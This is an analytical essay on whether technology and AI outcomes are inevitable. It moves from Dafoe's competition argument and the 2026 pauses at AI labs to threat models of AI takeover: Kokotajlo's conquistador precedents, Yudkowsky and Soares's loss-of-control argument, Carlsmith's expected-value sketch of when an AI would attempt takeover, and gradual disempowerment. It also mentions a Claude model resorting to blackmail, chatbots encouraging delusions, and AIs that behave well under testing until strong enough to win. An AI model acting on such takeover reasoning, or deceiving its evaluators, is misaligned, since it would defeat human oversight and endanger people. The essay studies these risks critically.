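Incentives alone do not make an outcome inevitable, since people sometimes turn down money. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, argued that such refusals tend not to last because of competition. If a rival gains wealth or military power from a new technology, a society that ignored it must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to the rival. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that technology merely opens the door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". This can happen without people wanting the result or even noticing the competition, because they may be copying successful neighbours or preparing for wars that never come.

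Diamond uses similar reasoning when he argues that neighbours eventually overwhelm a group that refuses to farm, and Hoffman's tournament between rulers depends on it too. Dafoe also uses it to explain why scholars disagree. Those who study particular inventions tend to conclude that ideas and decisions matter most, while those who study centuries see trends that nobody seems to control. He compares the second group to an observer who correctly notices that the tides follow the Moon, although someone still has to find the mechanism.

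Dafoe's main historical case is Japan. As he tells it, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until nobody in the country knew how. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships to demand trade, and after 15 years of upheaval a new government set out to modernize the country. Dafoe exaggerates the loss, because Japanese gunsmiths went on making matchlocks throughout the period. But Japan did fall far behind the West, and foreign warships did force it to modernize.

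The same case shows that a choice can achieve a lot before competition overrides it, since the Tokugawa peace lasted about 250 years. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggests that the sea protected Japan and that a state on the open steppe would have had much less freedom. If so, the pressure to adopt a technology varies from place to place. Dafoe thinks that military competition has declined in the modern era, though not disappeared.

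He argues that the price of computing determines roughly when each AI breakthrough is likely to happen. Researchers had the basic ideas behind neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Once computing is cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, so somebody will probably make the breakthrough even if others hold back. For similar reasons, he doubts that people can easily steer AI by speeding up its safer forms. They would have to find two workable paths, predict where each leads, and pick one that companies would not have followed anyway. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers concerned about safety developed it, but he suggests that without them, commercial demand might have led others to develop it about two years later.

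Yet one reason Dafoe gives for working at DeepMind fits poorly with determinism. He thinks that at pivotal moments a great deal depends on the ideas and character of a few people. The two views are compatible if competition selects technologies over decades and individuals decide what happens within a few crucial years. The long-run trend could then be robust even if events in the years that matter most to people now alive are highly contingent.

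### The critics' replies

Luke Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, a company developing AI that works for individual people. His *Technocalvinism* names the founders' position after John Calvin's doctrine that God decided in advance whom to save. Drago replies with examples of technologies that people had but did not use, or used and then lost. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but built no carts or wheelbarrows, although the Maya had long paved roads. Greeks built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

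A determinist can answer that wheels were of little use without animals to pull carts. Drago rightly objects that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, though this does not show that wheelbarrows would have saved much labour on steep ground. But if the best solution depends on local animals and terrain, as the determinist's answer implies, then a society in different conditions may follow a different branch of the tree, which makes the Aztecs weaker evidence for a single path.

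Renewable energy is Drago's best example. Solar power was once far too expensive to compete with coal, but governments subsidized it, manufacturers got better at making panels as they sold more, and the price fell until solar power could compete. Drago exaggerates when he says renewables produce close to half of electricity, since the world figure for 2024 was about a third. How much coal people burn depends on whether solar power becomes cheap in 2020 or 2060, even if, as the founders could reply, it was bound to become cheap one day.

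Drago wants to do the same for AI. He hopes that tools that make people more productive will improve through wide use, as solar panels did, and might remain competitive with full automation for a long time. He admits this is speculative. Both sides have a financial interest in their position, since his company would profit from such tools and Mechanize would profit from automation.

He also accuses the founders of acting as if they were wrong, because nobody needs to recruit engineers for something inevitable. But the founders claim that people can hasten automation, though they cannot prevent it. His objection does show that the date is open even by their own account, a consequence they say little about. If hiring engineers can bring automation forward, then laws and refusals can push it back.

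The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit raises a different objection in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, on the discussion forum LessWrong. He argues that the founders treat humanity's present lack of coordination as permanent, and that a better coordinated civilization could choose its own path of technological development. He also attributes their conclusion to self-interest, though that would not make it false. One reader replied that such a civilization might take 100 or 500 years to develop, while AI is a problem for the next 10 to 50.

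The reader's objection is strong if Kulveit means a general change in how humanity makes decisions. Countries can sometimes coordinate on a single technology much faster. In 1987 they agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, 13 years after two chemists first warned about them. But manufacturers were able to develop substitutes, and the Mechanize founders expect restrictions to work when that is possible.

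Other readers of Kulveit's post cited cases where people had limited a technology's spread or use. One noted that China kept silk-making from spreading west for centuries, despite the wealth it would have brought to anyone who learned the secret. Another pointed out that countries have fewer nuclear weapons now than during the Cold War, and have refrained from using them. The nuclear example is especially important because the founders treat nuclear weapons as the true test of whether people can control a technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or more countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Nobody prevented the invention of nuclear weapons, but treaties, alliances and threats seem to have strongly affected how many governments acquired them.

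*Human agency at stake*, a LessWrong post by the writer senyakk, accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that the distribution of its consequences is not. Owners decide where to introduce a machine, how fast, and for whose benefit. Senyakk even counts movable type as evidence for convergence. Chinese printers had it centuries before Gutenberg and found it awkward with thousands of characters, but computers have since made Chinese as easy to typeset as English. That convergence took centuries, however, and a gap of a few centuries between two societies is what historians of European expansion are trying to explain.

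### A forecast without a date

The Mechanize founders give no date for full automation. If people are still doing most of the world's work in 2100, a defender can say that automation has met a bigger obstacle than expected. Drago calls the position unfalsifiable, and in this respect it resembles an ultimate cause that a historian can adjust to fit any outcome.

The founders' rule that nobody can keep forgoing a technology that offers a quick, overwhelming advantage also has a version of the zebra problem. The rule would be circular if the only evidence that cloning lacks such an advantage were that nobody has adopted it. The founders do have independent evidence, since a clone takes decades to grow up. But one of Kulveit's readers thought that cloning could produce millions of people with the gifts of the greatest mathematicians, which would probably be an immense advantage. Nobody can count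 the rule's successes and failures until the founders name the irresistible technologies in advance and give some way of measuring the advantage.

Barnett was more precise in an earlier article that Drago quotes, where he guessed that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. This forecast is about wages, not automation itself, but it leaves plenty of room for other outcomes.

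Early farming, which several peoples developed independently, is probably the best historical case for convergence. But its timing and consequences varied widely. Highland New Guineans had farmed for thousands of years and still used stone tools and had no states when Europeans reached them in the 1930s, whereas Mexican farmers had gone on to build cities and empires. New Guinea is a counterexample to the founders' claim that certain technologies and social structures "must emerge at given developmental stages", unless a stage can last almost indefinitely.

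A determinist might expect New Guineans to have built states eventually, but colonial rule ended their independent development before this could be tested. The Spanish conquest did the same in Mexico. Mexicans now have steel, ships and computers, as the tech tree would lead one to expect, but most of them speak Spanish because of the conquest. Even if every country eventually has much the same AI, a great deal could depend on who has it first and what they do in the meantime.

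### The pauses of 2026

Competition between AI companies is a modern test of Dafoe's mechanism, which implies that companies in a close race will find it very hard to slow down. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, much as Dafoe would predict.

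Within months, several companies slowed down anyway. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a caution flag, though no formal agreement required companies to slow down. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September and later said that doing so had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him almost immediately.

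Anthropic then delayed pretraining its next model until at least January 2027, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a very large body of data. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his figures, six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and 12 to 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models.

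Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, which makes it better evidence of free choice than a pause after an accident. The delay may still have set Anthropic back less than it seems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up some of the lost time. UA.News' longer Chinese version, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, cites the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who argues that a slowdown suits the companies because each new generation of models costs far more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day of the announcement, though a broker also recommended them that day and they joined an MSCI index. If slowing down is profitable, a company that does so is following its economic incentives, and the delay is no evidence against the Mechanize founders' argument.

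Amodei does not expect voluntary restraint to be enough and wants Congress to make companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors. OpenAI proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improve. It added that it would rather never build superintelligence than have humans lose control over the future. Of all these statements, only this last one considers not building superintelligence at all, and nobody can know whether OpenAI would keep to it.

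When developers make separate promises to hold back, the chance that all of them do so falls as their number grows. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back from some dangerous step, the chance that all of them hold back is 73 percent with three developers, 59 percent with five, and 12 percent with twenty. For the same reason, five European rulers were unlikely to all turn down a useful voyage. Cheaper computing makes the problem worse by increasing the number of developers.

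A law or treaty could change the odds because it would bind many developers at once, much as the Ming court's decision bound every Chinese port. For now, though, the politics of AI looks more like divided Europe than Ming China. A federal law would normally need the signature of President Trump, who has been sceptical of calls to slow down. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagrees with those calls. An American law would not bind developers in China. AI companies might break competition law if they agreed among themselves to slow down, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether that would be legal.

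### Timing, form and destination

The founders of Mechanize accept that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology, so a delay of six weeks, or even several years, does not refute them. They claim that the eventual outcome is fixed, while most of the critics' examples concern timing or form.

| Technology | Effect of choices on timing | Effect on form | Did it arrive in the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
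| Modern guns in Japan | Delayed until the nineteenth century | The Japanese modernized under their own government | Yes |
| Silk-making in the West | Delayed for centuries | Imperial workshops controlled it at first | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Many capable countries never built them | Nine nuclear powers, and no use in war since 1945 | Yes |
| Solar power | Subsidies made it cheap sooner | Uncertain | Yes |
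| Anthropic's next model | Delayed by at least six weeks | More staff work on security and safety | Not yet known |

These cases favour the founders' view of where technology ends up. But most of them are technologies that became famous because they spread, so they cannot show how often a useful technology never comes into use. Human cloning is the clearest candidate, but it is too recent for anyone to know whether it will stay unused.

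However, when and how AI development reaches its end point can matter more than the end point itself. One of Kulveit's readers noted that a car travelling at 60 miles an hour stops whether the driver brakes gently or hits a wall. Another argued that even if superintelligence is inevitable, its consequences depend on how people develop it, and that a delay of one generation might give them time to learn how to do it properly.

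Barnett gives timing just as much weight when he defends his work in his reply to Kulveit, arguing that accelerating AI is justified because earlier medical breakthroughs could save billions of lives. If a few years can matter that much, the most important facts about AI may still be undecided even if its eventual arrival is fixed.

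## The argument that more capable AI must come to dominate

The founders of Mechanize expect AI to do nearly all human work, and welcome this. Other writers argue that people would then lose control of AI, or at least their influence over their own societies. Some argue from the example of the conquistadors, others from how AI systems acquire goals, and others from economic competition. Only those who argue from goals consider disaster nearly certain.

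### Small forces and large empires

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that small European forces with modest advantages quickly took over huge regions, and that a small AI might do the same. One of its examples is Afonso de Albuquerque, who helped the Portuguese king plan in 1506 to seize the main ports of the Indian Ocean. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers and, by Kokotajlo's account, had carried out the plan by 1513.

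Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally succeed with a tiny share of the world's resources, little knowledge of the place it invades, and bitter quarrels among its own leaders. It needs better technology and cunning than its opponents, but not much better. By cunning he means skill in strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks the conquerors gained from experience. Pizarro presumably learned from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa. Kokotajlo thinks equipment was only part of the explanation, because he doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have taken over Mexico.

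He therefore thinks an AI might not need any new physical technology, because better software for drones, cyberattacks and propaganda could be enough. He also suggests that the conflict might be between groups of humans rather than between humans and robots. One group with AI advisers might defeat the others, and the advisers might end up as the real rulers.

He says that he is not a historian, that he had not studied the cases in detail, and that they don't "prove anything about AI". He claims only that a takeover by a small AI, in mildly favourable circumstances, is less implausible than people sometimes think. This is a claim about what is possible, which is much weaker than the claim that AI must come to dominate.

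In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argues that conquest is largely diplomacy, and that a conqueror can start small because each victory brings allies for the next battle. He is answering the view that an AI would need godlike powers to overcome the rest of the world, since it would start out in a laboratory with almost no resources.

An invented example shows how much depends on the allies. Suppose a force of 500 must grow to 100,000, has a 90 percent chance of winning each battle, and is finished if it loses one.

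| Growth after each victory | Victories needed | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 4% |
| 50% | 14 | 23% |
| 100% | 8 | 43% |
| 200% | 5 | 59% |

With the same skill in battle, the force is about 14 times as likely to succeed if it triples after each victory as if it grows by a fifth. Cortés suffered a disastrous defeat in 1520 and survived because the Tlaxcalans took him in.

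### Disease, technology and failed expeditions

Several readers objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease, including Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize. Barnett argued that epidemics had destroyed American societies and that European technology and strategy had mattered relatively little. Kokotajlo replied that even after losing 90 percent of their people, the Aztecs and Incas would have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Barnett answered that a society that has lost so many people has practically stopped functioning. Kokotajlo then added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three long history books.

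The timing supports Kokotajlo's account of how the conquests began, since Cortés had captured Montezuma and allied with Tlaxcala before smallpox reached Tenochtitlan. Barnett's objection is stronger for the following century, and anyone who uses Mexico as a precedent for a lasting takeover must also explain that century.

Kokotajlo should probably have kept his caveat anyway, because civil war and hatred of a ruling people can cause disorder without an epidemic. As he said in the discussion, such conditions are common in history, so the caveat is a small concession.

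Kokotajlo's description of the technological edge as modest is also disputed. The historian Bret Devereaux thinks the military technology of Native American armies was thousands of years behind that of Old World farming societies, and that Portuguese warships were practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean. If he is right, the conquests show what a large edge can do, which hardly anyone doubts. Kokotajlo points out that many Spaniards gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, and that the Spaniards were nearly wiped out several times. Both descriptions fit the evidence because there is no common scale for steel, horses and diplomatic experience. For the same reason, it is hard to say which AI would have an edge over people comparable to Cortés's over the Mexica.

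Kokotajlo anticipates the complaint that he picked only successes. He replies that three such conquerors from one small region and period can hardly be a coincidence, and that few similar attempts failed. He also predicted that he would find a third case before he found Albuquerque. But anyone who searches for successful conquerors will find some, however many others failed.

When a listener at the talk asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that perhaps a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. Some were large expeditions. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men inland from the Florida coast in 1528, and only four survived. Hernando de Soto took about 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States from 1539. He and about half his men died there, and they founded no colony. Even Albuquerque failed to take Calicut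 in 1510 and Aden in 1513, and he had to capture both Goa and Hormuz twice.

Three successful conquests in four attempts would be a success rate of 75 percent, and three in twenty would be 15 percent. Either rate supports the claim that such conquests are occasionally possible, but doesn't establish how likely an AI takeover is. Anyone who wants to estimate that likelihood from history needs to count the failures as well as the successes.

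Small forces did best against centralized states with resentful subjects. Narváez and de Soto, whose expeditions failed, found no emperor whose capture would have given them power over millions of people. This suggests that an AI with a modest advantage would be more dangerous where control of one company, network or government office brought control of much else.

### A known endpoint and an unknown path

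Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a much stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Resources for Introduction*, an online supplement, distinguishes "hard calls" from "easy calls" about the future. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think there is one easy call: by default, people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it. How this happens is much harder to predict, just as a beginner playing against a strong chess program can be confident of losing but cannot predict its moves.

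Many earlier games support the chess prediction, whereas the prediction about AI depends on an argument about training. A review in Lawfare explains the first step, that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things. A chess engine protects its queen because that helps it win, and in this sense it "wants" to win. The second step is that an AI's wants will differ from the ones its makers intended, just as evolution selected people for survival and reproduction and they ended up craving ice cream. The third step is that an AI much more powerful than people would kill them as a side effect of pursuing its own goals.

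This argument has the form of an ultimate-cause claim. Like Diamond, Yudkowsky and Soares name a remote condition and a broad result, and leave open the events in between. They regard human extinction as a robust outcome of building such an AI. Their book includes a long story about a fictional AI called Sable, but showing that the story is unlikely would count against only one of many possible routes to extinction.

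Yudkowsky and Soares think people can still choose not to build superintelligence, but could not choose what happens after building it. Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, takes their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to claim that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligence. But the book's title begins with "if", and the review itself describes the book as a proposal to effectively outlaw progress in AI. The Mechanize founders hold almost the reverse of Yudkowsky and Soares's view, that nobody can prevent full automation but that it will probably turn out well.

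Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about AI systems weaker than superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence in an online appendix, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail and chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. They say one would expect such cases if AIs have "alien drives". Barnett and his co-authors reply that blackmail and flattery are distinctly human faults. Neither side said in advance which faults would count as alien. An AI that learned from human writing may also pursue almost any goal in a human-looking way, so human-looking behavior is weak evidence of what its goal is.

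Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to chatbots' friendly behaviour, because companies train them to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that we could explain away anyone's kindness this way, and could suspect a coworker who brings in home-made cookies of plotting to poison the office. The comparison is imperfect, since we have long experience of coworkers and none of superhuman AI. But if hostile behaviour supports the theory, friendly behaviour has to count at least a little against it.

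Weak evidence can add up. Suppose a dangerous AI would behave well in 95 percent of tests and a safe one in 99 percent. One good result multiplies the odds that the AI is dangerous by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, but a hundred multiply them by about 0.016. This holds only if the results are independent. An AI that would behave well until it was strong enough to win would pass all hundred tests, so passing them would not be evidence that it was safe. The two sides disagree largely about how likely such an AI is.

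They also disagree about the comparison with evolution. Barnett and his co-founders point out that evolution can act only on genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life, while training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. They therefore think training is more like raising a child. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will condemn it too. This is a good reason to expect more control than evolution had. But medieval Christians also grew up with that rule, and Italian bankers disguised interest as profits on currency exchange, which shows that people can learn a value and still find ways around it.

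The most important disagreement is about learning from mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only before an AI is able to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work "on the first try" once it is. Barnett and his co-founders see no reason to expect a sharp division between the two periods. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. AIs at that level would make mistakes that people could survive and correct. Those corrections would help later only if the faults of stronger AIs resemble those of weaker ones, and neither side can yet show whether they do.

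Joe Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, notes that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on assuming that AIs could take over very easily and in many ways. If takeover would be harder than that, an AI has to weigh the risk of failure. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, continued cooperation at 40 and a failed attempt at 0. It gains by trying only if its chance of success is above 40 percent. Cortés had less to lose from a gamble, because he had already defied his governor and faced arrest if he turned back.

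Kokotajlo's argument is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that people get only one try. If a modest advantage is enough to make a takeover possible, the first attempts may come from AIs that are quite likely to fail. A failed attempt could do great harm, but it would also warn people before a stronger AI tried.

### Losing influence without a conquest

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without any AI seeking power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. They compare a future in which these systems no longer need people to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens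 and can more easily ignore them.

AI could remove the need for people through ordinary competition. Firms that let AI make decisions would tend to beat firms that insist on human approval. A skilled worker takes years to train, but anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI system. People might also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which would make replacing them even more attractive. Governments would face similar pressure from rival states.

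Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on governments to protect people from the economy could move the problem to government rather than solve it. If a government taxed AI companies and supported everyone else, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing profits to influence laws and public opinion.

The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may struggle to obtain food and energy. It compares relative disempowerment to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. The comparison covers the long aftermath of colonization but leaves out how those peoples lost their land, often through war and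 broken treaties, so it is a poor example of disempowerment without conquest.

This argument relies on the same competition as Dafoe's, and the paper cites him. The larger the advantage of AI-run firms, the less time there is for a political response. Suppose firms that keep people in charge have 90 percent of a market and grow by 2 percent a year, while AI-run firms grow by 7 percent. The human-run firms would still have 78 percent of the market after 20 years and 45 percent after 50. If the AI-run firms grew by 27 percent a year instead, the human-run share would fall to 50 percent in ten years and 10 percent in 20.

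Kulveit and colleagues do not think the outcome is inevitable. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, but that people can still intervene. They claim that present incentives lead to a broad outcome unless people deliberately change them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, still considers the paper technologically determinist. He argues that it describes only feedback that makes matters worse and treats people as onlookers, even though disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance in the past. This criticism is partly unfair, since the paper discusses regulation, taxes on AI and norms against giving AI too much autonomy, though mostly as stopgaps. But it says little about political conflict beyond how an AI-equipped state might suppress it, and resistance could begin long before any state had such power.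 Jedlička mentions the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which was partly over AI and won limits on its use.

He also cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but admits that such revolts often had little lasting effect. They are evidence that people resist, but not that their resistance succeeds.

Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Dafoe uses almost the same metaphor to argue that competition pushes them through. Which description fits depends on whether a society can decline a technology without losing to its rivals. Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if countries do differ, those with the most powerful economies could be the ones where people have lost the most influence.

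### How far the historical objections reach

Historians' emphasis on local allies would refute the claim that a small force can conquer a large society alone, but not Kokotajlo's account, in which recruiting allies is central. Historians also point out that the allies had their own aims and could have refused, which Kokotajlo passes over quickly. The objection barely affects Yudkowsky and Soares's argument if a superintelligence would not need human help.

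The Tlaxcalans may be a better precedent for gradual disempowerment than for a sudden takeover. They got much of what they wanted in 1521, and the danger to their independence came later. Similarly, a company that hands decisions to AI to beat a competitor might win and find years later that it cannot take the decisions back.

Failed and slow conquests are a greater problem for Kokotajlo, because they lower the success rate one can infer from his examples and change what counts as a takeover. A participant in the discussion of his talk noted that the Spaniards at first left many local rulers in place and took a very long time to establish direct control. Slowness is no objection to Kulveit and colleagues, who expect a slow process, and it does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who predict an endpoint but not a date.

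The Incas learned to defeat Spanish columns within four years, and the Mapuche kept most of their independence for centuries. These cases count against Kokotajlo's argument if people could learn from failed AI attacks faster than AIs improved. Whether they count against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on whether humanity would get only one try, as they claim, because no one would survive a failure to learn from it. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, people might understand what was happening but no longer have the votes, wages or jobs to change it.

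Political choice is the greatest challenge to the gradual argument, because governments created many of the rules under which firms compete. If a rule required every competitor to keep people in charge, doing so would no longer put a firm at a disadvantage. Jan Kulveit himself criticized the Mechanize founders for treating poor coordination as permanent, so he can hardly object to this point in principle. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that choice matters before anyone builds a superintelligence. Kokotajlo's argument is compatible with almost any policy, since it concerns what an AI could do if it tried.

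The complaint that nobody can test an ultimate cause applies most clearly to Yudkowsky and Soares. The decisive test of their claim would be to build a superintelligence, and if they are right, nobody would survive to record the result. Kokotajlo needs only a few real examples to show that something is possible, but there is no agreed way to measure his looser comparison between conquistadors and AIs. Kulveit and colleagues' claim is the easiest to test because the changes they predict should become visible gradually.

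### How AI differs from a foreign invader

When one of Cortés's horsemen died, the loss was serious until a ship brought a replacement. An AI system, by contrast, could run more copies of itself if it obtained more computers, and a skill that developers trained into one copy would be available to all of them. It could therefore grow without recruiting anyone, which makes the conquistadors' dependence on allies less reassuring as a precedent. But identical copies share the same weaknesses, so a defence that worked against one might work against them all.

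Copying may also remove a limit on the growth of empires. A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk asked why nobody had conquered the whole world if each conquest makes the next one easier. Kokotajlo answered that communication and loyalty become harder to maintain over long distances. Another participant said that the Mongol Empire, by far the largest premodern empire by his figures, broke up within a generation. Copies of an AI could communicate almost instantly and might have the same goals, though copies with different tasks and memories could still conflict.

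Spanish forces also depended on ships from Cuba, Panama and Spain. AI systems have no distant base, and many already run in the countries they might threaten. But they still need electricity, chips and data centers, and people operate nearly all of the facilities that provide them. In that respect, an AI could depend on its opponents even more than Cortés did, until machines could maintain the supply themselves.

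The greatest difference is that people build the AI. The Mexica had no say in how Spaniards were raised, trained or armed, and could not have examined Cortés before he sailed. Developers can test a system, change its training, limit its access or decide not to build it. But companies also have a reason to give an AI access to their accounts and software, because it is profitable, just as Montezuma had reasons to let Cortés in. The people making these decisions are a tiny fraction of those at risk, and some expect to gain a great deal.

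Kokotajlo's point about invaders who knew little also fits AI poorly. Today's chatbots have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, while researchers understand only part of what happens inside them. But people have had years of warning about AI, whereas Atahualpa had heard nothing of events in Mexico. Kokotajlo raised a more encouraging comparison with Japan, whose rulers learned from the Dutch that Perry's ships were coming. The shogun stayed far from the Americans, so they could not seize him as Pizarro had seized Atahualpa.

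These differences make some dangers greater and others smaller, so the conquests cannot provide a probability for AI takeover.

### Contingency can make things worse

An outcome that is not inevitable can still be very likely. If historians showed that the Spaniards had a one in ten chance of failing in Mexico, the conquest would be contingent, but a Mexica ruler would still have had good reason to fear it. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI in a way that led to extinction. This is a personal estimate with no formal model behind it, but someone who accepted it would have good reason to worry while rejecting the claim that AI dominance is inevitable.

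Contingency also does not favour good outcomes. Montezuma exercised agency when he admitted Cortés, and his decision was disastrous for his people. Likewise, if the future of AI depends on the judgement of a few leaders, one bad decision could ruin an otherwise safe course. The companies that chose to slow down in 2026 could choose to speed up again. People would be safer if a good outcome could withstand a careless company, an unlucky accident or a reckless government.

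Jedlička gives another reason not to rely on human agency alone. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. He suggests that the expectation of superhuman AI could similarly produce severe social conflict before any such AI exists, which he calls a "social singularity". For example, a government that believed a rival was about to gain permanent control might start a war to prevent it, even if the rival's AI was much weaker than it feared.

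### What would count as evidence

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring people's influence partly by tracking the share of national income that goes to workers, which in the United States has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. They would also track how many major business decisions AI systems make, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and whether legislation becomes too complex for people to understand. They admit that they often have no independent standard for judging the results.

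The other two arguments need different evidence. The table suggests what to look for in each case.

| Argument | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| A modest edge can be enough for takeover | In realistic exercises, slightly better AIs recruit human helpers and take control of much larger organizations | In a full count of such exercises, prepared defenders nearly always stop them |
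| Superhuman AI leads to loss of control | Unintended goals survive many kinds of training, and stronger AIs hide them better | Researchers can identify an AI's goals, predict its behaviour, and find that the goals stay the same as it gains power |
| Competition gradually removes human influence | Wages and voters' influence fall as AI use rises, and attempts to reverse this fail | Societies use AI heavily for years while people keep their influence and can take decisions back |

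Researchers studying modest advantages would have to include every attempt, including failures, since a list of successes would repeat the problem with the conquistador examples. They would also need to define a modest advantage beforehand.

For Yudkowsky and Soares, good results from weaker AIs would be more convincing if researchers had first predicted how a system would behave with more power, then given it that power in a contained setting. A defender of their argument could still say that the AI had recognized the test. That reply would be reasonable if researchers found signs of this inside the system, but otherwise it would be another adjustment to save the theory.

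A falling share of income for workers would not establish gradual disempowerment, because people could still live well and influence the economy if they owned much of the capital. Attempts by governments or companies to take important decisions back from AI would be more informative. If a government or company succeeded with only moderate losses, people would still have a good deal of control. If several gave up because their rivals were pulling ahead, that would be strong evidence for the argument from competition.
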